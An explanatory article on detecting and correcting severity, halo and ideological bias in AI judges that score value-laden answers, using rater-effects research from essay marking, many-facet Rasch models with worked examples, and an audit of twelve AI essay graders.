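# Detecting and correcting severity and ideological bias in AI judges of value-laden answers

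## How human raters distort scores, and why AI judges are examined the same way

An AI judge is a language model that scores or labels a text by a written rubric. Researchers and AI companies use AI judges to grade the answers of other language models, mostly because human graders are slow and expensive. When an answer is either right or wrong, people can check the grade against an answer key. But AI judges now also grade answers about politics, morals and hate speech, which have no answer key.

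Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the state should tax large inheritances more heavily. The chatbot writes 300 words arguing that it should and gives the main objection one sentence. Two AI judges score this answer from 1 to 10, using the same rubric for accuracy, clarity and fair treatment of opposing views. One gives it an 8 and the other gives it a 5.

The answer is value-laden, meaning that it responds to a question on which informed people disagree because their values differ. Two economists can accept the same estimate of what the tax would raise and still disagree about whether equal starting points matter more than a parent's freedom to pass on savings. That makes the three-point gap hard to interpret. The second judge may be strict with every answer, or only with answers that favour higher taxes. It may have caught a wrong figure that the first judge missed, in which case the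 5 is the better score. The first judge may have given too high a score for accuracy because the prose was fluent. Or perhaps the gap is noise and a rerun would produce a 6 and a 7. We can't tell from a single pair of scores which explanation is right, and the remedies are very different. Adding three points to everything the second judge scores would be sensible if it is strict with every answer, but a mistake if it had caught a wrong figure.

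Examiners of school and university essays have had this problem for well over a century. Researchers use the term *rater effects* for patterns in the scores that come from the person scoring rather than the work.

### The main rater effects

Severity is a rater's general tendency to score lower than other raters or a reference, and its opposite is leniency. A marker who consistently gives 12 out of 20 where colleagues give 14 is severe. *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017), an overview of the statistics of human ratings, describes severity as the effect that researchers generally consider most pervasive and most damaging.

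A severe rater is not necessarily wrong. Wu (2017), in *Some IRT-based analyses for interpreting rater effects*, analysed 886 university entrance essays that 20 raters scored from 0 to 8, with two raters per essay. The harshest and most lenient raters differed by more than one point. Wu refuses to call this "rater error", because a rater who differs greatly from the others may be the best of them. Severity is always relative to a reference point, so the choice of that point affects who counts as severe. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, found that psychologists most often used the midpoint of the scale. This works only if the average performance really falls there. A chatbot whose answers are mostly good should average well above 5 out of 10, and a judge that scores it that way is not lenient.

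Central tendency is overuse of the middle of the scale, as when a marker gives nearly every essay between 9 and 11 out of 20. Saal and colleagues distinguish it from restriction of range, in which scores bunch together anywhere on the scale. A marker who only gives scores from 16 to 18, for example, restricts the range and is also lenient. Bunched scores can be correct if the essays really are alike, so checking them requires other raters' scores for the same essays. Wu mentions one motive human markers have for keeping to the middle, which is to avoid standing out. An AI judge that overused the middle would make a slanted chatbot and a fair one look more alike than they are.

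Halo occurs when a rater's overall impression affects the scores for separate criteria. For example, a rater may give an essay extra marks for its argument because the handwriting is neat. This distortion is hard to distinguish from real correlation between skills, since students who organise an essay well also tend to have larger vocabularies. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, call the real correlation "true halo" and the distortion "illusory halo". They list three causes of illusory halo: a general impression can affect every score, one striking feature can dominate, or the rater may not understand how the criteria differ.

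One way to tell the two kinds apart is to have a single rater score all the criteria, then have different raters score one criterion each. If the scores for different criteria are less alike in the second arrangement, part of the resemblance in the first was illusory. This method can still miss a halo, because the same striking feature may sway all the raters. Eckes and Jin tried a statistical model that sorts raters into those with and without illusory halo. In one of two sets of marks from a German language exam, it flagged three of 12 raters. But it fitted the data no better than a simpler model without halo, so the evidence that those three showed illusory halo is weak.

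The halo effect also depends on the order of the criteria in the rubric. In *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect* (2020), Kim had 11 newly trained raters score 30 essays with the criteria in the usual order, in reverse and in random order. The halo was weaker in random order. Kim also notes that halo can leave the overall ranking of essays intact, or even make it more reliable, while it ruins the profile of strengths and weaknesses. The profile is what matters for the inheritance answer, because someone may well publish the fairness score on its own, and a fairness score that mostly repeats the clarity score measures the wrong thing.

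Drift is a change in severity over time. A marker who gives an essay 14 on Monday and would give it 12 on Friday has drifted. Baird, Hayes and colleagues (2013), in *Marker effects and examination reliability*, describe a study in which ten raters spent a week scoring the writing of 8,285 schoolchildren. Nine grew harsher and one grew more lenient. The evidence is mixed, however. Meadows and Billington (2005), in *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability*, report a study in which judges kept their personal level of leniency across ten years despite retraining.

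Inconsistency with no direction can be mistaken for drift. In a British inquiry of the 1930s, reported in United Press Association's *Chance of Pass* (1935), 14 experienced examiners marked 15 scripts twice, 12 to 19 months apart. They changed their verdict of fail, pass or credit in 92 of 210 cases. That count alone doesn't show whether the examiners had become harsher or more lenient, or had just wavered. An AI judge doesn't get tired, but its provider can replace the model while keeping the same name. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that severity shifted at all five changes of model version.

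Differential severity, also called differential rater functioning, is severity that changes with a feature of what is judged. For example, a marker might score boys' essays as other markers do but girls' essays two marks lower, whereas a marker who was simply severe would score both lower. The comparison has to be between essays of equal quality, because a lower average for girls could also mean that their essays in that batch were weaker. Eckes looked for gender bias in a study of the same German exam and found none in the raters as a group. Individual raters could still have been biased in opposite directions, because their biases would cancel out in the average. Statistical models can also miss such biases. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that the usual models give each rater one constant severity for everybody, which is unrealistic if raters treat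 some people differently.

### Ideological bias as a kind of severity

A judge is ideologically biased if it scores answers more severely when they lean in one political or moral direction than when they lean in another, even though they are equally good by the rubric. For example, a judge has this bias if it repeatedly gives 5 to a decent case for a higher inheritance tax and 8 to an equally decent case against it.

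The psychologist Cyril Burt described ideological bias in human examiners in 1936, in a passage that Pilkington (1967) reprints in *The Problem of Subjectivity in Marking in English Composition*. Burt wrote that in subjects that turn on taste or doctrine, two examiners from the same school of thought may agree with each other more than they should, and seem hostile to the marks of a third. Pilkington had eight lecturers mark eighty essays alone and then in pairs, with severe markers matched to lenient ones. The pairs' marks varied less and were closer to the average of all eight lecturers. Pairing works there because the two markers err in opposite directions. It doesn't correct a bias that all the judges on a panel share, and their agreement will make the biased scores look reliable.

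A judge's bias in grading differs from its opinions. A language model may support inheritance tax when asked about it, yet score essays for and against it by the same standard, just as a socialist examiner can give a conservative essay the top mark. A model may also decline to take a side when asked and still grade one side lower. A questionnaire about a model's politics therefore gives a reason to test its grading, but cannot replace that test.

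A judge can give one side a low score without being biased. If the answer in favour of the tax misstates the current rate, and the rubric has a criterion for accuracy, the judge should take points off. To test for bias, evaluators can give the judge pairs of answers with equally serious errors on opposite sides and check whether it deducts as many points from each. Matched pairs are needed because a judge that checks one side's figures more closely is biased even if every mistake it penalises is real.

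The definition has a gap, because "equally good by the rubric" assumes the rubric is fair. A rubric that gives credit for discussing inequality and none for discussing property rights itself favours one side, and a judge who applies it faithfully will be classed as unbiased.

### What agreement statistics miss

People who test a judge usually compare its scores with human scores and report how well the two agree. Three statistics are common.

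Correlation, usually Pearson's, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Percentage agreement is the share of answers to which both raters give the same score. But Meadows and Billington explain that when most answers fall into one category, two raters will match most of the time without any skill. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means identical scores. A variant, quadratically weighted kappa, treats a near miss as partial agreement and penalises each disagreement by the square of the gap between the scores. According to Sunkavalli, evaluations of AI essay graders usually use this variant or a correlation.

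Three invented judges score five invented answers about the inheritance tax, each of which has a reference score. The strict judge scores every answer two points below its reference score. The erratic judge misses the reference score by two points, sometimes above and sometimes below. The slanted judge scores answers in favour of the tax two points too low and matches the reference score on the others.

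| Answer | Reference | Strict judge | Erratic judge | Slanted judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (for the tax) | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| B (against) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| C (for) | 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| D (against) | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| E (for) | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Average | 6.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Correlation with reference | | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Percentage agreement | | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Kappa | | −0.09 | −0.14 | 0.32 |
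| Quadratically weighted kappa | | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

The strict judge scores every answer two points too low, giving a 4 to an answer worth 6, yet its scores correlate perfectly with the reference. The correlation formula subtracts each rater's average from that rater's scores, which removes the two-point difference. Percentage agreement does reflect the difference, but it is 0% for both the strict judge and the erratic judge. Adding two points to every score would fully correct the strict judge's scores, but adding a constant would not correct the erratic judge's.

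The slanted judge is the most worrying because it has the ideological bias yet beats the strict judge on percentage agreement and both kappas. It does so because it agrees perfectly on the answers it does not mark down. Its correlation of 0.89 would pass for excellent in most reports, and anyone choosing among the three judges by kappa would pick it. The numbers are invented for illustration, but the problem is general because none of these statistics reflects which side an answer is on.

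In a real history examination described by Baird and colleagues, 40 markers each marked the same 30 candidates. The average correlation between markers was very high, but Baird and colleagues call this traditional indicator misleading because the markers clearly differed in severity and sometimes disagreed widely about particular candidates. With one marker per script, the 95% interval around a candidate's total covered 24% of the mark scale.

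Whether a rater's severity does harm depends on how the scores are used. In 1890 the economist Francis Edgeworth compared two examiners' marks for 400 English compositions. One examiner marked lower by a constant amount, about 20 marks where the average was 227. In *Problems in Probabilities* Edgeworth called this a "personal equation" and excluded it from the calculation because it doesn't change the order of the candidates. This reasoning holds when the same examiner marks every candidate and a fixed number of prizes goes to the best. It fails when everyone above a fixed mark gets honours, because a harsh examiner then puts some candidates below the line who would otherwise have passed it.

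When one judge ranks five chatbots, its severity doesn't affect their order, but it does affect their scores. If a chatbot scored 7.4 out of 10 for fairness, another judge with identical correlations might have given the same answers 5.4. Differential severity can distort even the ranking if the chatbots lean in different directions.

### From essay examiners to AI judges

Early studies mostly showed that marks varied widely. In 1912 Starch and Elliott sent copies of one English paper to 142 teachers, whose marks, according to Meadows and Billington, ranged from 50 to 98 out of 100. Geometry marks were no more consistent. The terms for rater errors came from psychology. Kim traces the halo effect to a 1907 study by Wells, in which ratings of authors' separate literary qualities tended to follow their general merit. Thorndike's 1920 research made the effect widely known, and in 1922 Kingsbury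 listed it with two others, high or low raters and the fear of making distinctions, now called severity and central tendency. Saal and colleagues credit Kneeland (1929) with the word "lenient" and Ford (1931) with "severe".

Researchers agreed on the names of rater errors but measured them in different ways. Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles from 1975 to 1977 and found four ways of calculating halo and three of calculating leniency, so two studies could report "halo" and mean different statistics. In 1989, Linacre provided a common framework with the many-facet Rasch model, or facet model, which splits a rating into the quality of the work, the severity of the judge, the difficulty of the criterion and the steps of the scale. Language testers adopted it because writing and speaking exams depend on human raters and can decide who enters a university. *Detecting and measuring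 rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (Myford and Wolfe, 2003) is a practical guide to using the model to find severity, central tendency, halo, randomness and differential severity in a set of scores.

These methods require only a record of who gave which score to what, not an understanding of what goes on inside the rater. AI judges produce the same record, which is the main argument for applying the methods to them. It also limits what the methods can show. They can reveal that an AI judge's scores for accuracy and clarity move together too closely, but the explanations used for human raters, such as fatigue or handwriting, don't carry over. AI judges are easier to study than people in one respect. Sunkavalli was able to have every available judge score every sampled essay several times, which no exam board could ask of its examiners.

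Differences in severity may be small. In the history exam paper that Baird and colleagues describe, differences between markers accounted for only 5% of the variation in marks, while differences between candidates accounted for more than 60%. Those markers were humans grading a school subject, and AI judges may behave differently. The spread that Sunkavalli measured among AI essay graders was many times that of trained raters. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), a study of ratings of summaries, fits the facet model to human and AI raters separately, with a severity value for each.

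## How a facet model separates a judge's severity from the quality of an answer

A low score can come from a poor answer or a severe judge. A facet model estimates how much each contributes by comparing many scores at once. If judge B gives lower scores than judge A to the same 100 answers, the quality of the answers can't explain the difference. Likewise, a single judge's severity can't explain why every judge gives one answer a lower score than another.

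### The equation

The facet model predicts how likely a judge is to give one score rather than the score just below it. Eckes sets it out in a chapter of the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009):

ln [ P(k) / P(k − 1) ] = θ − α − β − τ(k)

The left side is the log odds of the next higher score. To get the odds, divide the probability of a score k, say a 7, by the probability of a 6. If a judge would give an answer a 7 three times as often as a 6, the odds are 3. The natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, so the log odds are 1.1 logits. The four terms on the right are also in logits:

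- θ (theta) is the quality of the answer.
- α (alpha) is the severity of the judge. It has a minus sign because severity lowers the odds of a higher score.
- β (beta) is the difficulty of the criterion. If judges generally give fewer points for fair treatment of opposing views than for clarity, fairness is the harder criterion.
- τ(k) (tau) is the scale step, meaning how hard it is to get from k − 1 to k. Judges may give 7s freely and almost never a 10, and then the step from 9 to 10 is high.

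Software estimates the values that best fit the actual scores. The equation depends only on differences between values, so the analyst has to choose a zero point, usually by setting the panel's average severity to 0. A judge with a severity of 0.5 is then half a logit more severe than the panel's average. Eckes and Jin (2021) mention expert benchmark scores as another possible reference.

Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the severity gap gives the factor by which two judges' odds differ, which is 1.65 for a gap of 0.5 logits. If judge A is equally likely to give the inheritance tax answer a 6 or a 7, and judge B is 0.5 logits more severe, B's odds of giving a 7 rather than a 6 are 1 divided by 1.65, or 0.61. When B gives one of those two scores, it gives the 7 in 38% of cases, compared with 50% for A. The same factor applies to every pair of neighbouring scores and to every answer.

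The number of points an answer loses to a judge's severity depends on the answer's quality. On a five-point scale with steps at −2, −0.7, 0.7 and 2 logits, half a logit of severity lowers the score of an answer of quality 0 by about 0.36 points on average. It lowers the score of an excellent answer of quality 3 by only 0.16 points, because that answer is already close to the top of the scale. Adding a constant to a strict judge's scores is therefore only a rough correction. The facet model makes the correction in logits and then converts the result back into points.

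Eckes applied the model to one sitting of the German language exam, in which 18 trained raters scored essays by 307 candidates on a four-level scale. The harshest rater was at 2.40 logits and the most lenient at −2.24. Moving from the harshest rater to the most lenient, a gap of 4.64 logits, multiplies the odds of the next higher level by about 100. For an average candidate, the difference was 1.23 levels. Eckes then calculated a "fair average" for each candidate, the score the model predicts from a rater of average severity. One candidate, scored by the two harshest raters, had a raw average of 4.33 and a fair average of 4.84, enough to move from the second-highest level to the highest. The correction would have changed the level of 53 candidates, or 17%.

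### Judges need answers in common

Suppose two companies publish fairness scores for their chatbots, 7.4 from judge A and 6.1 from judge B. If the judges didn't score any of the same answers, no statistical method can determine whether the second chatbot is less fair or judge B is more severe.

An analyst can link two judges by having both score some of the same answers, or by having both score anchors, which are answers whose quality the analyst has fixed in advance. Judges A and C can also end up on one scale without a shared answer if each of them shares some with B. In the German exam, 17 of the raters worked in pairs, and the pairs formed three separate groups. The exam board had an 18th rater score two essays from each of the others' workloads. Without that rater, nobody could have compared severity between the groups.

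The estimates are still imprecise when few ratings link the raters. In that exam, the standard error of a rater's severity was 0.30 logits with 60 ratings and 0.15 with 204. Exam boards accept this imprecision because raters' time is expensive. Having every AI judge score every answer is usually affordable, so the missing links are mostly between scores that different organisations publish.

### What the fit statistics show

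Once the model is fitted, it gives an expected score for every rating. The residual is the difference between the actual and expected scores. To get a fit statistic for a judge, analysts divide each residual by the spread the model predicts, square the result, and average over all the judge's ratings. A value near 1 means the judge's scores scatter about as much as the model predicts.

The fit statistic has two versions. *Outfit* counts all ratings equally, so a few bizarre scores, such as a 2 for an answer that should have got an 8, can raise it. *Infit* gives more weight to the ratings that carry the most information about the judge, and it responds more to persistent inconsistency. Values well above 1 suggest an erratic judge, while values well below 1 mean that the scores are too predictable, which can be a sign of central tendency, halo, or raters copying each other. Linacre's rule of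 thumb accepts values from 0.5 to 1.5, while other researchers prefer roughly 0.7 to 1.3.

Analysts can also use residuals to find the answers or criteria that give raters trouble. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* did this for eight human raters and 17 small open-weight AI judges, who scored 1,600 summaries of news articles. The paper classed a rating task as "hard" for a group if its residuals were larger than that group's median. On factual consistency with the article, 75% of the tasks were hard for the AI judges and 51% for the humans. On coherence, 35% were hard for the AI judges and 57% for the humans. Someone planning to use these judges would know to check their consistency scores first.

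Good fit doesn't rule out bias. Suppose a judge is 0.4 logits too severe with right-leaning answers and 0.4 logits too lenient with left-leaning ones. If the model predicts a variance of one squared point for the judge's scores, the bias raises the judge's infit from 1 to only about 1.16 (1 plus the square of 0.4), which is within even the narrower limits.

The same thing happens with people. Khamboonruang (2023), in *Detecting Differential Rater Severity in a High-Stakes EFL Classroom Writing Assessment*, studied three teachers at a Thai university who marked opinion essays by 42 students from their own and each other's classes. Their infit values were almost perfect, at 0.97, 0.99 and 1.03. Yet one teacher was 1.58 logits more severe with a colleague's students than with his own, so at equal ability his own students had almost five times the odds of the next higher mark. That colleague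 was also more severe with the first teacher's students, by 1.10 logits, or three times the odds. The harshest of the three teachers showed no significant bias toward any class, though she was 0.70 logits more severe with female students than with male ones. The samples are small, and the first teacher marked only seven of the colleague's students. But favouring one's own class is close to the bias that matters here, which is favouring one's own side.

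### Adding a term for political direction

To look for favouritism of this kind, analysts add a term to the equation for each combination of judge and group:

ln [ P(k) / P(k − 1) ] = θ − α − β − τ(k) − φ

Differential severity, written φ (phi), is the extra severity that one judge shows toward answers that lean in one political direction. If judge A has a φ of 0.3 for right-leaning answers, it is 0.3 logits more severe with them than usual.

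The usual software is Linacre's Facets. According to the Winsteps manual page *Bias interaction DIF DPF DRF estimation*, Facets first estimates quality, severity, difficulty and steps without the interaction term φ, and then fixes those values. Next it adds up the residuals for each combination, such as judge A's scores for right-leaning answers. If the sum isn't zero, there is an interaction. Dividing the sum by the statistical information in those scores gives a first estimate of φ in logits.

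The program estimates the quality of the answers from the judges' scores before it looks for bias in the residuals. If all the judges score left-leaning answers too high, the excess becomes part of those answers' estimated quality and doesn't show up in the residuals.

### Why a bias that all judges share is invisible

Suppose two judges score the same 200 political answers, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning. These are their invented average scores in logits, after the model has allowed for criterion difficulty and scale steps:

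| | Left-leaning answers | Right-leaning answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Judge B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Judge B is 0.4 logits more severe than judge A. Left-leaning answers are 0.3 above the overall average and right-leaning ones 0.3 below it. Without an interaction between judge and leaning, judge A should therefore average 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 for left-leaning answers. It averages 1.0, which is 0.1 higher. The other three combinations of judge and leaning also differ from their expected averages by 0.1, in one direction or the other. An interaction of 0.1 logits changes the odds by a factor of only 1.11, and Khamboonruang cites 0.5 logits as the threshold for serious bias of this kind. Anyone reading this output would conclude that both judges are nearly even-handed.

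But both judges scored the left-leaning answers higher, A by 0.8 logits and B by 0.4. The average gap is 0.6, which multiplies the odds of the next higher score by 1.82. Here are three explanations of it:

| | True advantage of left-leaning answers | A's bias toward the left | B's bias toward the left | Resulting gap for A | Resulting gap for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning answers are better | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
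| Both sides are equally good | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Right-leaning answers are better | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

All three explanations fit the scores equally well, and so do infinitely many others. Adding any number to the quality of every left-leaning answer, and the same number to every judge's severity toward left-leaning answers, leaves the probability of every score unchanged because the equation subtracts severity from quality. More answers or reruns would make the estimate of 0.6 more precise, but they wouldn't show how much of it is bias. More judges would help only if at least one were known to be unbiased. The program adopts the first explanation by default, which gives the interaction terms of ±0.1.

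The model can separate judge A's severity from judge B's because both score the same answers. No answer leans both left and right, so nothing links the two directions, just as nothing linked the two companies whose judges had no answers in common.

Shared severity is just as hard to detect. The two harshest raters in the German exam gave the same score to 60% of the essays they both rated, and their scores correlated at 0.84. By the usual standards they were among the best pairs. Eckes could tell they were harsh only because he could compare them with 16 other raters. If the exam board had hired just those two, the model would have estimated both raters' severity as close to zero.

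High reliability within a panel doesn't show that its quality estimates agree with another panel's. In the study of news summaries, the facet model's reliability for distinguishing good summaries from bad ones was 0.95 for the AI judges and 0.86 for the humans, though the AI panel had twice as many members, which raises reliability by itself. The two panels' quality estimates had a correlation of only 0.37. This rose to 0.69 when the researchers kept only the expert human raters and the larger AI judges, so noise from untrained raters and weak models probably explains much of the mismatch.

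The same problem affects Eckes's finding that the German exam's raters showed no gender bias as a group. Women's essays came out 0.66 logits above men's, which could mean that the women wrote better or that all the raters favoured them. Eckes concluded that the difference was real, citing earlier research that included a meta-analysis of 165 studies, which found a slight female advantage in verbal performance. That conclusion is reasonable, but the earlier research showed only the direction and rough size of the difference, so it can't rule out that all the raters were a little generous to women. Political answers don't allow even this check, because any study showing that left-leaning or right-leaning answers are generally better would itself have needed unbiased judges.

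### Anchor pairs, and who may call them equal

An anchor pair consists of a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer whose quality the analyst has declared equal. If the declaration is correct, any average gap in a judge's scores for such pairs is bias. Suppose judges A and B also score a set of anchor pairs:

- If A favours the left-leaning answers by 0.8 logits and B by 0.4, the whole gap in the main set was bias.
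- If A favours them by 0.2 and B favours the right-leaning answers by 0.2, the left-leaning answers in the main set really were better by 0.6.
- If A favours them by 0.5 and B by 0.1, half of the average gap was bias. Subtracting each judge's bias from its gap in the main set leaves 0.3 for both A (0.8 − 0.5) and B (0.4 − 0.1).

Comparing the judges' corrected gaps provides a check on the last calculation. If the gaps differ by more than chance allows, at least one judge treats the anchors differently from the other answers, and the correction isn't reliable. For example, a judge might be fair on taxes but unfair on abortion, and anchors about taxes wouldn't reveal the unfairness. The check can't detect this problem if every judge treats the anchors differently in the same way.

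Detecting a small bias takes many ratings. At the precision of the German exam, with about 200 ratings for each side, a gap between the sides has a standard error of about 0.2 logits. That is precise enough to detect a bias of 0.8 logits clearly but not one of 0.2, which would take roughly 900 ratings for each side. An AI judge can produce that many quickly, but they need to come from many different pairs. Scoring the same 20 pairs 45 times would measure the judge's bias on those pairs very well but provide little information about its bias on others.

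Analysts sometimes treat two political answers as equal without saying so. Linacre's *Dummy facets and group-anchoring for interactions* describes two ways to set up the program, using novice and expert raters as the example. One fixes the group effect at zero, so any difference between the groups stays in the values of their individual members. The other sets the average of each group's members to zero and measures the groups separately. For political answers, the first setting would attribute the 0.6 to the quality of the answers. The second would treat the two sides as equally good on average and attribute the 0.6 to a separate term for direction. The choice takes only a few lines in the settings, and the scores can't show which is right.

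A more open method fixes the quality of the answers with human scores. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) did this in *Rating the Raters*, where they measured nine AI models' ratings of hate speech on a scale set by people. The interaction term then shows where a model departs from the human raters. But if the humans share a bias, it becomes part of the standard, and a model without that bias will look biased.

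Evaluators can also build pairs of answers that are equal in quality, for instance by putting one wrong figure in each answer and leaving one major objection out of each. This works for criteria that involve counting, but less well for how convincing an argument is. Even errors are hard to match, since people disagree about which ones matter. Another option is to have left-leaning and right-leaning reviewers look at every pair and keep only those that both groups accept as equal. However, this removes the disputed pairs, where a judge's bias may be greatest.

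None of these methods produces a neutral authority. The best option is probably to have reviewers from both sides approve the pairs and then publish them. Critics could drop the pairs they reject and recalculate the result. A company could then claim, for example, that its judge's bias is below 0.3 logits, assuming the two answers in each of these 300 pairs are equally good. That claim is narrower than "our judge is unbiased", but others can test it.

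### Whether to change the model when judges don't fit it

Anchors fix the zero point for bias, but the rest of the analysis depends on the equation. Researchers disagree about what to do when judges' scores don't fit the equation.

In the facet model, severity cancels out of any comparison between two answers. If one answer has a quality of 2 and the other has a quality of 1, the log odds differ by 1 for every judge, strict or lenient. Rasch modellers call this invariance and regard it as a requirement for measurement, much as a ruler must give the same difference in height whoever holds it. Sachdeva and Boudol defend this position for AI judges. They argue that the data must fit the model and that poor fit is a finding about the raters, the questions or the concept. In their view, changing the equation to remove the misfit would hide that finding.

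Other researchers argue that judges differ in how well they tell answers apart. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (by Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin) calls equal consistency among judges a strong assumption that may be unrealistic. Generalized models drop this assumption by multiplying an answer's quality by a number specific to each judge, called discrimination. A judge with a discrimination of 0.5 scores two answers that are 2 logits apart as if they were 1 logit apart.

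Letting discrimination differ between judges describes real judges better, but severity loses its simple meaning, because which judge is stricter can then depend on the answer. Suppose judge A has a discrimination of 1, judge B has a discrimination of 0.5, and everything else in the equation is zero. For a good answer with a quality of 2, A's log odds of a higher score are 2 and B's are 1, so B looks severe. For a poor answer with a quality of −2, A's log odds are −2 and B's are −1, so B looks lenient.

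Discrimination also determines how much weight each judge's scores carry. The information in a judge's scores grows with the square of its discrimination, so a judge with ten times the discrimination of another can carry a hundred times the weight. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) warns that ratios this large make the estimates unstable and hard to interpret, and caps discrimination at 1.

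Weighting judges by their discrimination is a serious problem for value-laden answers. The generalized model has no answer key, so it estimates a judge's discrimination from how well its scores follow the panel's shared ranking. If nine judges had similar politics and a tenth ranked the answers differently for good reasons, the model would give the tenth a low discrimination and largely ignore it. The facet model would weight all ten equally and flag the tenth as a misfit, and a person could then read its scores and decide who was right. This is a good reason to start with the facet model when the answers are political.

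Keeping the fixed model can also cause errors, because a judge may be strict at only one point of the scale, for example by almost never giving more than a 7. *When Cut Scores Impact Human Ratings*, a conference paper from April 2026, adds a term for severity at each scale step. In a simulation and an analysis of real ratings, this kind of strictness affected who passed and who failed. Ignoring it also distorted the estimates of overall severity, which the facet model is supposed to provide. The extended model fitted essay ratings better than the standard one, but its extra terms require more data. Linacre recommends at least ten observations for each point of the scale, and a judge that hardly ever gives a 1 or a 10 may not supply them. A sensible compromise is to fit both models and see whether the conclusion about bias changes.

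Mignemi and colleagues add the most terms. In their model, a rater can have a separate bias toward each subject, discrimination can change during the work, and the score for one subject can depend on the quality of the one before. They tried the model on ratings of smells and of health professionals. The effect of the previous subject matters less for an AI judge that scores each answer in a fresh conversation, though it could matter if one prompt contains a whole batch. The model doesn't correct for shared bias, because it assumes that each rater's individual biases average out to zero and are independent of each other. A preference that all judges have for one side therefore still ends up in the estimated quality.

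Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used the graded response model for AI judges instead of a facet model. It predicts the probability of a given score or higher, whereas the facet model compares neighbouring scores. They gave each judge four versions of the same instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. Each version has its own discrimination and score thresholds, but the quality of an answer is the same in all four. They rejected a Rasch-type model because it would have required equal discrimination for all versions, and they wanted to test whether small changes in wording matter.

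The test has two stages. The first checks whether a judge is consistent. The spread of quality among answers with the same score must vary by less than 10% between versions, and more than 70% of the variation in estimated quality must reflect real differences rather than estimation error. Only judges that pass are then compared with human ratings. This order makes sense because agreement with humans means little if a typing error can change it.

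An ideologically biased judge could still pass both stages. It could pass the first by consistently marking down right-leaning answers, however its instructions are worded. It could pass the second because that stage compares the overall distributions of quality estimates from the judge and from humans, not the estimates for each answer. If a judge gave left-leaning answers the values that humans give to right-leaning ones, and vice versa, the two distributions would be identical and the distance between them would be zero. Calculating the distance separately for left-leaning and right-leaning answers would reveal the swap.

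## Twelve AI judges scoring student essays

Researchers have tested these methods most thoroughly on student essays, because exam boards and schools have scored so many of them. For AI judges, one of the fullest tests is Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit, which measured severity, halo and version changes and tested corrections for them. The essays have no labels for political direction, so the audit didn't test ideology. It shows how AI judges behave as raters and how far correction can go on an easier task than grading political answers.

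The audit covered 2,377 essays in two languages. The main set was 977 Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each ENEM essay gets 0 to 200 points on each of five criteria, in steps of 40, for a total of up to 1,000. The other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters scored every essay. The 12 judges were models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. Each scored every essay three times, except Claude Sonnet 4, which became unavailable before the English essays were scored. The 110,571 calls to the models cost about $460 in total.

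Sunkavalli pre-registered the main tests, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before data collection began. The only record of the pre-registration date is in the author's own files. The tests of corrections came later and are exploratory.

### Similar correlations, very different scores

The table gives each judge's results on the Portuguese essays. Typical error is the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference from the human score. The last column shows the typical error that remains after removing the judge's average difference. It follows from the other columns because the square of the typical error equals the square of the average difference plus the square of the remainder.

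| Judge | Average difference from human score | Correlation with human score | Typical error | Error without the average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 | 181 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 | 163 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 165 | 160 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | 166 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 | 161 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | 167 | 155 |
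| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | 186 | 156 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | 204 | 160 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | 210 | 159 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 | 158 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 | 153 |

The most lenient and the harshest judge are 219 points apart, while all the correlations lie between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same correlation, 0.53, yet their scores for the same essays differ by 149 points on average. In the real exam, a third person marks the essay whenever the first two totals differ by more than 100 points, according to the candidates' handbook, *Redação do Enem 2023* (2023).

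The English essays allow a direct comparison with human raters. The two trained raters' average scores differed by no more than 1% of the scale, while the AI judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. The range across 11 judges will nearly always be wider than the gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations and found that the judges' was 8 to 15 times the one estimated from the human pair. That ratio is rough because each set of essays had only one pair of human raters.

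Severity also depended on the task. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the judges kept nearly the same order from lenient to harsh (Kendall's tau was 0.89, where 1 means identical order). Rewording the English rubric changed the order more, with a tau of 0.56. Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones changed some judges' severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. An offset measured on school essays therefore can't be used to correct the same judge's scores of inheritance tax answers.

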